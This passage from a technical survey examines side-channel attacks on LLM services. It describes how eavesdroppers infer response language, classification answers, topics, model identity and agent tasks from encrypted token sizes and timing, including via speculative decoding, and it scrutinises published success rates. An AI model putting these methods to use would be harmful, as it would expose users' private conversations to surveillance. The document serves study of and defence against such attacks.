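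Languages need different numbers of tokens for similar content because a tokeniser builds its vocabulary from the most common text in its training data. It can encode a common English word as one token, but it splits words from less well represented languages into several. With tokenisers designed mainly for English, some languages need up to 13 times as many tokens as English. Even in models built for many languages, some need 2.5 times as many.

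The raw count would mostly reflect how much text the user submitted, so the attack uses two ratios:

token density = bytes of output / number of output tokens

output–input ratio = bytes of output / bytes of input

The encrypted traffic reveals both byte counts, whether or not the service streams its responses. The second ratio helps because the same sentence takes more bytes in some languages than in others. Russian, for instance, stands out because each Cyrillic letter takes two bytes in UTF-8, while most Latin letters take one.

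Zhang and colleagues had three translation models translate 1,000 sentences into each language and recorded the typical range of both ratios. They then looked for the language that best matched a set of one user's translations. With 50 translations from English and exact token counts, the average precision was 82.5% on Tower, which was tested on ten languages, 77.3% on M2M100 and 80.6% on MBart50. With a single translation, precision on Tower fell to 48%, far above the 10% expected from random guessing. Using either ratio alone gave about 70% on Tower.

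The attack's accuracy varied widely between languages. It always recognised Chinese and Russian, but often confused Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, which have similar spelling and word structure. An eavesdropper could therefore identify someone reading Russian with near certainty, but could much less reliably tell whether someone was reading Spanish or Portuguese.

An attacker can use timing instead of the token count. Because these models take nearly the same time for every token, dividing the bytes of output by the total time gives a number proportional to token density. The attacker does not need to know the time per token, as long as it is the same in the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a client in Ohio and a server in Oregon, subtracting the network's round-trip time. Precision was 83.2%, 75.8% and 81.3% on the three models, almost the same as with exact token counts.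 However, the server handled one request at a time, so other customers' requests caused no delays.

### Token counts that reveal an answer

In the classification experiments, a model chose one of two answers and then explained its choice, as a system that suggests a diagnosis might. Zhang and colleagues found that models often explain one answer at greater length than the other. Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, wrote more when it judged two arguments dissimilar than when it judged them similar. An attacker can therefore guess the answer from whether the response is longer than a threshold, adjusted for the length of the input.

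How well this works depends on the examples in the developer's prompt that show the model its task. When the examples explained both answers at equal length, the attack on Gemma2-9B had an average precision of 63% to 67% over 12 tasks with exact token counts, compared with 50% for random guessing. Precision rose to 79% when the examples exaggerated the model's own tendency in explanation length, and fell to 55% when they went against it. For GPT-4o, precision was 87% over five tasks with exaggerated examples.

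The best-known results use timing alone. *Time Will Tell* reports in its introduction success rates of 79.7% on Gemma2-9B and 74.7% on GPT-4o over the internet. But its detailed results for Gemma2-9B average 75.8% over the 12 tasks, and 79.7% is the score on one of them. The paper also reports that GPT-4o trailed the open models by 0.9 percentage points, which fits 75.8% better. All of these results come from the condition that favours the attacker, in which the prompt contains exaggerated examples.

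GPT-4o was a harder target because other customers' requests affected its speed. On the researchers' own machine, the correlation between token count and total time was at least 0.987, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For GPT-4o it was 0.37, and the time per token could more than double from one moment to another. Zhang and colleagues compensated by sending their own request every minute to measure the current speed. On one of the five test days, this raised the success rate by 6 percentage points. Sending these requests, like sending training prompts, does not make the attack active.

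A success rate of 75% sounds more threatening than it would often be in practice. The tests contained equal numbers of both answers. Suppose that an attack with 75% recall and a 25% false-positive rate targets a diagnosis that applies to one patient in twenty. By the formula for precision given earlier, with 19 healthy patients for each sick one,

precision = 0.75 / (0.75 + 19 × 0.25) ≈ 14%

so about six of every seven people it flags would not have the diagnosis. The attack would do more damage where both answers are common, or where the attacker already suspects a particular person.

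Asking the model for explanations of a fixed length does not reliably remove the signal. When Zhang and colleagues requested 60-word explanations, the success rate fell from 88% to 62% on GPT-4o but stayed at about 80% on Gemma2-9B.

### What remains when services group or pad tokens

Sending two tokens in one message reveals only the sum of their lengths. In the example above, "Your knee may need rest." would produce 9, 9 and 6 instead of six separate lengths. "Avoid the sun this week." has different token lengths but the same three sums, so it becomes another candidate. Padding also hides sizes, but does not change the number or timing of messages.

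An attacker can cope with the lost detail by inferring an attribute instead of the text. *Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses encrypted packets to infer the sizes of the tokens inside them and whether the server produced them with an optimisation such as speculative decoding. From this, the attack predicts private attributes of users in medical and financial applications. Its accuracy was 71% to 92% on a service running vLLM, an open-source serving program, and 50% to 90% on ChatGPT. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than chance for an attribute with two equally common values, but well above chance for one with ten. Like McDonald and Bar Or's topic classifier, the attack outputs a label and recovers no wording.

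In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole conversations, including the prompt, from services that had adopted some defence. They first surveyed how services streamed responses. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's own chatbots both grouped and padded tokens, and the study did not attack them. APIs usually grouped a few tokens per message without padding. Chatbots that other companies built on those APIs often had no protection, because the company's own server unpacked the groups and sent the tokens to the user one by one. An observer near the user could therefore see every token length despite the model provider's defences.

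The study measured the effect with medical and legal questions, each from one of ten topics. A classifier tried to identify the topic, first from the number of tokens that arrived together, then from that number and the tokens' character lengths. The last column shows how closely the recovered response matched the true one character by character, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the medical result and then the legal one.

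| Service | Topic from token counts | Topic with lengths added | Character match of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot, single tokens | 73% / 55% | 98% / 93% | 0.45 / 0.90 |
| DeepSeek's API, one to three tokens | 73% / 54% | 94% / 89% | 0.38 / 0.71 |
| Chatbot built on GPT, single tokens | 11% / 11% | 92% / 89% | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| GPT-4o's API, about two tokens | 11% / 10% | 73% / 81% | 0.47 / 0.49 |

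Grouping tokens in pairs kept the attacker from recovering much of the wording. The character match was almost half lower for GPT-4o's own API than for the chatbot built on GPT, though the topic remained easy to identify. By then, OpenAI had also stopped using a fixed group size, so Weiss and colleagues' assumption that every message held exactly two tokens no longer applied.

In a simulation, padding had a stronger effect, removing the information in the lengths and reducing accuracy to roughly the values in the token-count column. For GPT-4o that is about 10%, the chance level for ten topics. For DeepSeek it is still 73% on medical questions, because the model produces several tokens at once when the text is easy to predict, so the number that arrive together depends on the text. The GPT-4o result conflicts with Soleimani and colleagues' success on ChatGPT, and *NetEcho* suggests that OpenAI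 may have changed how it streams.

### What NetEcho recovers

NetEcho begins with a database of conversations that the attacker has held with the same application, each stored with its trace. Given a victim's trace, it retrieves the conversations with the most similar traces. A language model on the attacker's computer then writes a response similar to those in the retrieved conversations, while the program blocks any token or group of tokens that doesn't fit the observed lengths. This is stricter than Weiss and colleagues' method, whose model sometimes deviated from the observed lengths to produce a better sentence.

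A second model infers possible prompts from the recovered response. The attacker submits these prompts to the application, compares the resulting traces with the victim's, and keeps the prompts whose traces match best for another round, up to three times. Across six services and 1,200 conversations, the attack cost about $55 in API fees and took about 150 hours of GPU computing.

The paper reports that NetEcho has an average success rate of 95% and recovers about 70% of the information in each conversation. A conversation counts as a success if the recovered prompt and response have an average similarity of at least 50% to the originals. The 70% appears to be an average of three similarity scores, for characters, words and meaning, so neither figure is the share of words recovered correctly.

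These scores start from a high base. The medical prompts all asked which disease on a list best matched a patient's symptoms, so two prompts about different patients had much of their wording in common. The study scored the retrieved conversations too, before NetEcho had written anything. Averaging the three scores over the six services gives:

| Recovered text | Retrieved conversations | NetEcho's final guess |
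|---|---|---|
| Medical responses | 57% | 66% |
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Legal responses | 63% | 83% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |

For medical prompts, then, nearly all of the similarity was present before reconstruction began. Retrieval uses the victim's trace, so the first column already includes some leaked information, such as the likely disease. But a patient's own symptoms would distinguish one of these prompts from another, and a gain of three points suggests that reconstruction recovered little about them. On GPT-4o's API, NetEcho's reconstructed medical prompts were slightly further in meaning from the originals than the retrieved prompts were, yet 96% of the conversations still counted as successes.

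The legal responses are the strongest evidence that an eavesdropper can recover actual wording. On a chatbot that ran an open model and sent tokens one at a time, the character match reached 0.94, compared with 0.42 for the retrieved text. In that test, the attacker had the advantage of using the same model as the victim and a database from the same collection as the test clauses. Recovery became less accurate as responses grew longer, because one wrong word that fits the lengths can cause the model to predict the next word incorrectly.

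Cosine similarity for legal prompts also improved, but only to between 0.54 and 0.58. If the scale is comparable to Weiss and colleagues', that is close to the score of the guess that confused mental focus with weight loss.

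## Identifying topics, models and tasks from the traffic pattern

An eavesdropper can often learn whether somebody asked a chatbot about a protest by using a classifier to compare the victim's whole traffic trace with labelled traces. Although this kind of attack does not recover any text, it does not need token lengths, so it can work against services that send several tokens in one message.

It works because models answer similar questions in similar ways. A model asked whether something is a crime will often give a short direct answer, then a few paragraphs about laws and penalties. Asked for a recipe, it lists ingredients and steps, and when it refuses a request it usually stops after a sentence or two. These habits affect how many messages the service sends, how large they are and how they are spaced. The wording can change every time, as long as traces on one topic resemble each other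 more than they resemble the rest. For a trace F, the ideal score is

score(F) = P(F | target topic) / P(F | any other topic)

and the attacker flags every conversation that scores above some threshold. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real service, so attackers train classifiers to approximate the ranking that the ideal score would give.

### Picking out one topic

Whisper Leak, the attack that McDonald and Bar Or published in November 2025, tests traffic for one topic at a time. They chose the legality of money laundering and had a language model write 100 questions about it. They sent each question 100 times to each of the 28 models, which gave 10,000 target traces per model. For background traffic, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They inserted extra spaces at random to make every query unique, so that a provider's cache would not distort the timing.

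McDonald and Bar Or then trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes of the encrypted records and the gaps between them. LightGBM builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. The third was a version of BERT, a model trained on ordinary text, which they adapted by turning ranges of sizes and times into new "words". They trained each classifier on 80 of the phrasings and tested it on the other 20, repeated this five times with different phrasings held out, and reported the median AUPRC.

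With the best classifier for each model, the AUPRC was at least 98% for 13 of the 28 models and above 97% for 17. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 models exceeded 98%, but their table lists only 13 at that level. The table below covers nine of the models and gives the best result for each from sizes alone, from times alone, and overall.

| Model and host | Tokens per message | Sizes only | Times only | Best overall |
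|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Turbo, Alibaba | 4.4 | 98.9% | 71.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 1.0 | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 17.7 | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 55.3 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
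| Nova Pro, Amazon | 1.0 | 74.9% | 57.6% | 77.5% |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

Message sizes provided most of the information when a service sent one token per message. On Gemini, which sent large groups of tokens, timing was slightly more informative than size, and on Claude 3 Haiku the two together were much better than either alone. But group size didn't reliably predict how exposed a model was. The attack scored 99% on Qwen2.5 Turbo, which sent more than four tokens at a time, and 77.5% on Amazon's Nova Pro, which sent one. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that architecture or grouping may explain the weaker results, but grouping can't explain the result for Nova Pro.

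McDonald and Bar Or tested three OpenAI models on both OpenAI's and Microsoft's servers, and all three were harder to classify on Microsoft's, by 5 to 8 percentage points. They also varied the setting that controls how random GPT-4o's responses are and found no statistically significant effect on classification.

These scores come from an easy version of the problem. Most of the 100 phrasings ask in slightly different words whether money laundering is illegal, so the 20 held-out questions closely resemble the 80 that the classifier trained on. The background questions range from rainbows to coding courses, and McDonald and Bar Or did not deliberately include questions close to the target topic, such as whether tax evasion is a crime. A classifier could therefore have done well by recognising brief legal explanations in general. An observer looking for political dissent would have to recognise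 a broader topic and distinguish it from more conversations that resemble it.

### One conversation in 10,000

McDonald and Bar Or do not state how many background traces they used for testing. If they held out a fifth of them, as they did with the target phrasings, each test had 2,000 target traces and about 2,343 background traces. Random guessing would then score an AUPRC of about 46%, close to their four lowest scores, which are between 46.2% and 46.6%.

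On a real network, far fewer than half of all conversations would concern money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each target. They report that for 17 models, an attacker could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. Microsoft, where both researchers work, wrote on its security blog that a government or an internet provider could "reliably identify users" who asked about monitored subjects.

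That precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. For recall r and false-positive rate f, the formula for precision given earlier becomes

precision = r / (r + 10,000f)

and the false-positive rate needed for a precision p is

f = r(1 − p) / (10,000p)

An attacker who accepts finding only 10% of the targets but wants 90% of flags to be correct needs a false-positive rate of about 1.1 in a million. McDonald and Bar Or used 11,716 background questions, too few to measure a rate that low.

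The projected figures seem to result from a very small number of errors. At 50% recall, the classifier finds 1,000 of the 2,000 target traces. The table shows how a few false positives among 2,343 background traces would affect precision at this recall, both in the test and in the projection.

| False positives | Precision in the test | Projected precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 10.5% |
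| 3 | 99.7% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 2.8% |

All four projected values appear in McDonald and Bar Or's results for 50% recall, and 10.5% appears for four different models. At 10% recall, one false positive gives 2.3%, which also appears several times. The match is an inference from their table, and it is imperfect because a few entries, such as 3.2% and 4.0%, do not correspond to a whole number of errors in a test of this size.

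If the inference is right, "100%" means that the classifier wrongly flagged nothing in a sample of about 2,300. The results for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers show how sensitive that figure is to a few errors. Projected precision falls from 100% at 5% recall to 2.3% at 10%, apparently because the attacker in the test lowered the threshold to catch 200 target conversations instead of 100 and also flagged one non-target conversation.

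A classifier that makes no errors in a sample may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false positives in n conversations is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. With n = 2,343, the false-positive rate could be as high as about 1 in 780, which at 10% recall would mean a precision below 1%. That test size is inferred, but even if the classifier had made no errors on all 11,716 background questions, the same calculation would support a precision of only about 4%. The true precision could be far higher, but McDonald and Bar Or would have needed about 2.7 million background conversations without a false positive to establish 90% in this way.

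The paper acknowledges the problem in general terms. It says that its projections extrapolate from the test set to an extreme imbalance and should be interpreted conservatively. Microsoft's blog adds that the volume and diversity of the data limit the estimates.

McDonald and Bar Or call their results a lower bound on what an attacker could do, because attackers could collect more training data, design better classifiers, observe longer conversations, and combine several conversations from the same user. More training data did improve all three classifiers, the BERT-based one most, in a larger collection of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o. They did not test conversations of more than one turn. They also concede that varied traffic and network noise could make a real attack less effective than theirs, so "lower bound" is too strong a term.

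Combining a user's conversations could make the classifier's flags much more reliable. Suppose one user in 10,001 asks about the topic in two conversations and the others never do, and the classifier has 50% recall and one false positive per 2,343 conversations. A single flag is right 10.5% of the time. If errors are independent, two flags on the same user are right more than 99% of the time. In practice, errors would probably cluster by user, because somebody who studies banking law might set off the classifier every week.

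Even a precision of 10.5% would be useful to some observers. A flagged conversation would be about a thousand times as likely to be a target as one picked at random from the traffic. A police force could therefore use the flags as a list of people to investigate by other means, even though nearly nine in ten of the flagged conversations would not be targets.

All of these measurements predate the changes that OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft made to their services between August and October 2025.

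### Which model is answering

McDonald and Bar Or trained a separate classifier for each model on each service. An eavesdropper using the same method would need to know which model the victim was using, but the destination address often reveals only the company.

*LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) shows how to identify a model from its traffic. The method is intended for customers who buy access through a reseller and want to check that the reseller is running the model it advertises. They can do this by recording the traffic on their own connection, but an eavesdropper on that connection could record the same trace.

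The method relies on inter-token times, which differ between models because larger models do more computation for each token and models of the same size differ in design. Alhazbi and colleagues ran 16 small open models on one graphics card and found average inter-token times from 2.9 milliseconds, for a Llama model with one billion parameters, to 9.9 milliseconds, for a Gemma model with nine billion. The spread around each average was small enough that most models were easy to tell apart.

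Sending the responses from Qatar to Sweden hid these differences. The average gap between packets rose to between 57 and 176 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 100 milliseconds or more. Network delay alone would make the packets arrive later without widening the average gap, so the increase suggests that tokens were arriving in bundles of roughly 13 to 21. A neural network trained on the raw times and sizes memorised its training data and failed on new traces. Alhazbi and colleagues then summarised each half-second of traffic in 36 statistics, such as the peak packet rate and the regularity of the gaps. With these statistics, most models had F1 scores above 0.85 on new data, where F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

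They also tested ten commercial models through the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The average F1 score across the models was 85% on traffic from a different day. It fell to 74% when they trained the classifier in Qatar and tested it in Sweden, and to 71% when the traffic passed through a virtual private network with an exit in Germany. Random guessing among ten equally common models would score about 10%.

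Most of the errors confused models from the same company. Because the statistics include packet sizes, some of the success in separating Claude from ChatGPT may reflect how the two websites format their messages rather than how the models generate text. These fingerprints also go out of date. The small models ran about ten times slower on an ordinary processor than on a graphics card, and Alhazbi and colleagues accept that a hardware change would require new training data.

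In a larger test, Pouryousef and colleagues downloaded ten open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, sent each of them 60 prompts 100 times, and recorded the resulting 60,000 exchanges. They trained random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on the answer, to identify the model or the type of prompt. In a separate experiment, they tried to identify what teams of AI agents were working on. They measured success by ordinary accuracy or by balanced accuracy, which is the average recall over all the options.

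Their abstract and introduction give higher figures than their detailed results:

| What the observer identifies | Chance | Abstract | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, out of 10 | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Type of prompt, out of 6 | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% from responses alone, 65.1% from all traffic |
| Task of a team of agents, out of 10 | 10% | up to 90.7% | 85.3% or 86.0%, depending on how the team is organised |

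The detailed figures are the better guide because Pouryousef and colleagues describe how they obtained them. In the model and prompt-type tests, for instance, no prompt appeared in both the training and test data.

Burst statistics were the most useful for identifying the model. A burst is an unbroken run of packets travelling in one direction, and an observer can describe it by its size, its duration and the pause before the next one. Burst statistics alone identified the model 94.2% of the time, almost as often as the full set of 168 statistics. Individual packet sizes were enough 87.8% of the time, timing 66.5%, and total volume and direction only 30.2%. Removing the burst statistics cut accuracy by about nine percentage points, while removing any other group made no difference or raised it slightly.

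Pouryousef and colleagues checked this ranking with a measure that does not depend on the choice of classifier. The mutual information between a trace X and a model M is

I(X; M) = H(M) − H(M | X)

where H(M) is the uncertainty about the model before seeing the trace and H(M | X) is what remains afterwards. With ten equally likely models, H(M) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. They estimate that the sizes of the response bursts remove 3.02 of these bits and that the gaps between packets remove 1.68.

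Part of that signal may have little to do with language models. The size of the smallest burst in a response hardly varied for any given model, but it took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues attribute this to records that the serving software adds. Even the model's name could have this effect if every message contained it, because names differ in length. They conclude that the fingerprint reflects the whole deployed system. Their classifier could distinguish two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base, although its most common mistake was to confuse two models with different architectures.

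The classifier was less accurate when the victim's traffic differed from its training data. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when Pouryousef and colleagues wrapped each prompt in extra instructions that left its meaning unchanged, and to between 75.0% and 88.8% when they changed the randomness of the responses. They did not retrain the classifier on the altered traffic, though an attacker who noticed the change could. Adding candidate models reduced accuracy less, from 98.5% with five models to 92.2% with twenty.

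### The type of request

Pouryousef and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model to identify the type of prompt. The six types were summaries, code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests.

The size of a prompt revealed much about its type. A request to summarise a text, for example, includes the text. The median encrypted request ranged from 78 bytes for one type to 1,388 for another, and outgoing traffic alone was enough to identify the type 51.7% of the time. Since users could easily write longer or shorter prompts of any type, Pouryousef and colleagues gave more weight to a test that used only the responses. Its accuracy was 67.4%, slightly higher than with all the traffic.

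This figure varied widely across the ten models, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The classifier often confused code and mathematics, since both produce long, structured answers at a similar pace. The experiment also used only ten prompts of each type, two of which were in the test set at a time, so it covers a narrow range of what people ask.

Revealing that somebody asked for code rather than a summary harms their privacy less than revealing that they asked about money laundering. However, the two experiments are hard to compare. McDonald and Bar Or separated one narrow topic from everything else, which is easier than sorting every prompt into broad categories whose members may have little in common.

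### Agents and teams of agents

An AI agent uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out with tools such as web search or a code interpreter. It may call the model many times for one request. The order of the calls and the pauses between them depend on the task, which gives an observer more information.

Pouryousef and colleagues studied teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. They report 2,838 recorded runs in the abstract and 3,970 in their description of the method. Some teams had a central planner (a "star"), and in others every agent could talk to every other (a "graph"). The observer saw only the traffic between the agents and the model.

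With all the statistics, the classifier identified the kind of task with a balanced accuracy of 85.3% for graphs and 86.0% for stars. To find out how much the workflow alone reveals, Pouryousef and colleagues removed every statistic that depended on packet or burst size. Accuracy fell to 54.0% and 58.7%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. Padding that hid every size would therefore still leak some information about the task.

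An observer who could see only one agent's traffic was right 66.5% of the time when the team was arranged as a graph and 78.0% when it was arranged as a star. The arrangement mattered more than the number of agents in view. A classifier scored 83% when trained and tested on the same arrangement, but 52% when trained on one and tested on the other. An eavesdropper would therefore have to know how the victim's team was arranged, or collect examples of every likely arrangement.

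The benchmark favours the attacker in several ways. Pouryousef and colleagues hosted the models themselves and recorded the agents' traffic inside the machine that ran the experiment, so internet delays did not disturb the timing. All the agents used the same small model. Every test was closed-world, meaning that the traffic always belonged to one of the categories the attacker had trained on. Because the servers streamed each token in its own message, the results do not show how well the attacks would work against commercial services that pad or group their tokens.

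In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial service. Their attack, AgentPrint, targets GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. They picked 50 of the most popular GPTs and wrote 150 prompts for each, designed to trigger its special functions. An automated browser ran the conversations, yielding 7,311 usable traces. They note that major providers had already begun to group and pad tokens. This hides word lengths but does little to disguise an image download or a long wait for an outside tool.

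AgentPrint divides each trace into 1,800 equal slices of time and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice. A type of neural network often used for images then finds patterns in these counts. When an agent generates a picture, for example, the trace shows a short text, a pause and a large burst of data. The network identified which of the 50 agents was in use, with an average F1 score of 0.866. That result includes traffic to other websites, such as those the automated user visited by following links in the response. With only the traffic between the user and ChatGPT, the score was 0.824.

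The choice of agents made the task easier. Zhang and colleagues left out agents with no special functions and discarded short responses that contained only text. The network tended to confuse agents that mostly produced text.

They also tested an open-world setting, which is unusual in this literature, where the victim may be using an agent the attacker has not trained on. The score fell only slightly, to 0.848, but unfamiliar agents accounted for just 428 traces, about 6% of the total. ChatGPT offered more than 755,000 GPTs in October 2024, and the 50 in the study account for only two-thirds of the use of the top 500. An eavesdropper on a real network would therefore encounter unfamiliar agents far more often, and the same false-positive rate would produce many more false alarms.

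Zhang and colleagues then asked what a person's choice of agents reveals about their job. They used a US database of occupations to match each agent to the work activities it can help with, then ranked 12 broad occupational groups by how well they fit the agents a person used most. For 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, the right group was among the top three 73.9% of the time. The rate fell to 58.9% when they included all 923 occupations in the database. Picking three groups at random would succeed 25% of the time.

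The simulated users' jobs and the attack's occupation profiles came from the same database, which probably inflates the result. A study of 49 real people is a better check, and it placed the right group among the top three 69.1% of the time. However, the participants reported which agents they preferred, and nobody recorded their traffic. The experiment therefore shows that someone's work can be partly inferred from a list of their favourite agents. It does not test whether an eavesdropper could compile such a list over weeks of ordinary browsing, because AgentPrint assumes that the victim talks to one agent at a time and does nothing else online.

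## Speculative decoding observed and probed

Speculative decoding is one reason the pace of a response, and often the size of its messages, depends on its content. It lets a server write predictable text in fewer steps than surprising text. An eavesdropper can record the resulting pattern, and a classifier can use it to tell conversations apart even if nobody knows its cause. An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt can also word the addition so that the length of a delay reveals a fact about the rest of the prompt.

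### Drafting, checking and rolling back

Suppose a response so far reads "The capital of France". A small draft model proposes the next five tokens, which are "is", "Paris", a comma, "which" and "lies". The main model processes all five in one pass and computes the token it would have generated at each position. Its first three tokens match the draft, but its fourth is "and" instead of "which". The server keeps the first three draft tokens, adds "and", and discards "which" and "lies". The next round of drafting starts after "and".

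Engineers call the discarding step a rollback. The server has to discard "lies" because the draft model chose it to follow "which", and that word is no longer in the text. The round still makes progress because, as Google's *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction* explains, the main model produces the correct token for the position where it rejected a guess. If it accepts all five guesses, the same pass produces a sixth token.

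Most services pick tokens partly at random, so acceptance is a matter of probability. If the draft model gave token x the probability q(x) and the main model gives it p(x), the server accepts x with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

After a rejection, the system picks a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave less probability than the target model did. Each token then appears as often as it would without drafting, so speculation changes the speed of a response but not its likely content. The average acceptance rate is the overlap between the two models' probabilities, the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all tokens. It is close to 1 in the middle of a stock phrase, where both models give the same word a high probability, and much lower where many words could follow.

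Every round produces at least one token. It produces a second if the main model accepts the first guess, which happens with probability a, and a third if it accepts the first two, with probability a². With k guesses per round,

expected tokens per round = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With k = 5 and 75-millisecond rounds, an acceptance rate of 0.9 yields 4.7 tokens per round on average, or one every 16 milliseconds. A rate of 0.5 yields about 2 tokens per round, or one every 38 milliseconds.

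*Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the speed-up over ordinary decoding as the same expression divided by kc + 1, where c is the time for one guess divided by the time for one pass of the main model. If a pass takes 50 milliseconds and a guess takes 5, then c is 0.1 and a round takes 75 milliseconds, as in the example. Ordinary decoding would take 50 milliseconds for every token, predictable or not. Speculation makes the predictable text 3.1 times as fast and the less predictable text only 1.3 times as fast, and this difference causes the leak.

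In real text, the chance that a guess is accepted varies a great deal, although the formula assumes it is the same for every guess. In *DSpark*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a drafting method on a four-billion-parameter model. A round produced an average of 5.6 tokens on mathematics, 5.1 on code and 3.5 on everyday chat. If rounds took equally long, code would arrive almost 50% faster than chat. Liu and colleagues found that the number of tokens per round also varied within a single response and between requests of the same kind. With a scheme that copies its guesses from earlier text, most code-editing requests averaged between 1.1 and 15 tokens per round, depending on how much the answer repeated the prompt.

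An observer might see these numbers in either of two ways. Some servers send all the tokens of a round in one message, so a round of four tokens makes a larger message than a round of one. Others send each token separately, so a round of four tokens makes four messages that arrive almost together, followed by a pause.

### Timing other people's responses

Carlini and Nasr carried out the first timing attacks of this kind in 2024. They began by running five methods with public code on their own server. One was standard speculative decoding and the others were related techniques, such as Medusa, which adds prediction layers to the main model instead of using a second one. A simulated eavesdropper recorded when each encrypted packet arrived.

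In the simplest test, the victim asked for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers. Only the first list is easy to guess, and the eavesdropper could tell the two apart almost every time. Carlini and Nasr cut off every response at 150 tokens so that its length would not reveal which list the victim had requested.

A second test involved conversations about either medical symptoms or programming. ChatGPT played the user and replied up to eight times. After ten messages, the eavesdropper correctly identified the topic in 89.5% to 99.8% of conversations, depending on the method, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy rose as the conversation went on. These results can't be used to rank the methods by safety, because several of the methods required a different underlying model.

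The two topics in this closed-world test favoured the attacker. Programming answers contain repetitive, predictable code, but many other subjects may be no more predictable than medical advice.

### The GPT and Claude models of 2023 and 2024

Carlini and Nasr could not see which techniques OpenAI used, so they first checked whether its models answered easy requests faster than hard ones. They timed the first 100 tokens of responses to requests such as counting to 100 or writing a short program. The GPT-4 release of June 2023 was equally fast on both. The preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023 and January 2024, were about 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the full release of April 2024 was twice as fast on easy requests. In the example above, the acceptance rate would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.83 to double the speed.

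The attack worked better with each of these releases. It also worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and on larger Claude 3 models than on smaller ones. Carlini and Nasr suggest, based only on release dates, that providers had put more effort into speeding up their newer models.

The eavesdropper distinguished the two number prompts with 94.7% accuracy even on GPT-3.5, the least exposed OpenAI model in this test, after training on 250 responses to each prompt. At a stricter threshold, it identified half of the target responses with no false positives. If the 500 test responses were evenly divided between the prompts, the true false-positive rate could still have been as high as 1.2%.

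The classifier seems to have learned to detect a difference in the delays between tokens. For about the first 50 tokens, both prompts produced similar timings. After that, the ordered list began to arrive in a repeating pattern of one slow token followed by two very fast ones, while the random list kept its steady pace. Carlini and Nasr infer that the server had switched to a different way of generating text. Generating three tokens per round would produce this pattern.

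Claude 3 Opus at first seemed much safer, with the attack succeeding only 60% of the time. Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the tenth packet of one response might contain different tokens from the tenth packet of another, and their timings no longer lined up. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so an attacker could work out from a packet's size how many tokens it held. Carlini and Nasr used the sizes to realign the timings and then distinguished the two prompts every time.

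They also attacked the ChatGPT website, using an automated browser. The victim asked for a three-paragraph story in one of ten languages, 300 times per language, and the eavesdropper examined the first 400 packets of each response. The statistical method from the earlier tests identified the language correctly less than 30% of the time. A neural network that used both packet timings and sizes reached 49% on GPT-4 and 48% on GPT-4o, compared with 10% for random guessing. It did best on German, Russian and Chinese. It distinguished medical from programming questions with 79% and 82% accuracy after a single response.

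Neither result is good evidence about speculative decoding. The network's input included packet sizes, which could distinguish Russian from English even without speculative decoding, because Russian takes more bytes per letter. The topic test used 40 questions, each repeated 20 times, and Carlini and Nasr do not report keeping any question out of the training data, so the network may have learned to recognise individual questions. Timing can also vary for reasons other than speculative decoding. Pouryousef and colleagues found longer gaps between packets for some types of prompt than for others on the same model, but could not separate the time spent generating tokens from the effects of the serving software.

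Carlini and Nasr reported their attack to OpenAI in January 2024 and to Anthropic in April. By 2025, both companies were grouping and padding tokens in their chatbots, so the services have changed since Carlini and Nasr measured them.

### How long a fingerprint lasts

To see how long an attacker could keep using a trained classifier, Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on the first day and tested them for a month. Accuracy stayed high throughout on Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet. On GPT-4 Turbo it declined slowly, perhaps because the servers changed often or because the number of people using them changed. On GPT-3.5 it stayed high for about a month and then dropped suddenly to random guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

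Encrypted traffic from other services also changes over time. *SEROA* (2026) tested three classifiers of general network services that had scored above 90% when training and test traffic came from the same period. Their scores fell to about 75% when the test traffic was newer than the training traffic.

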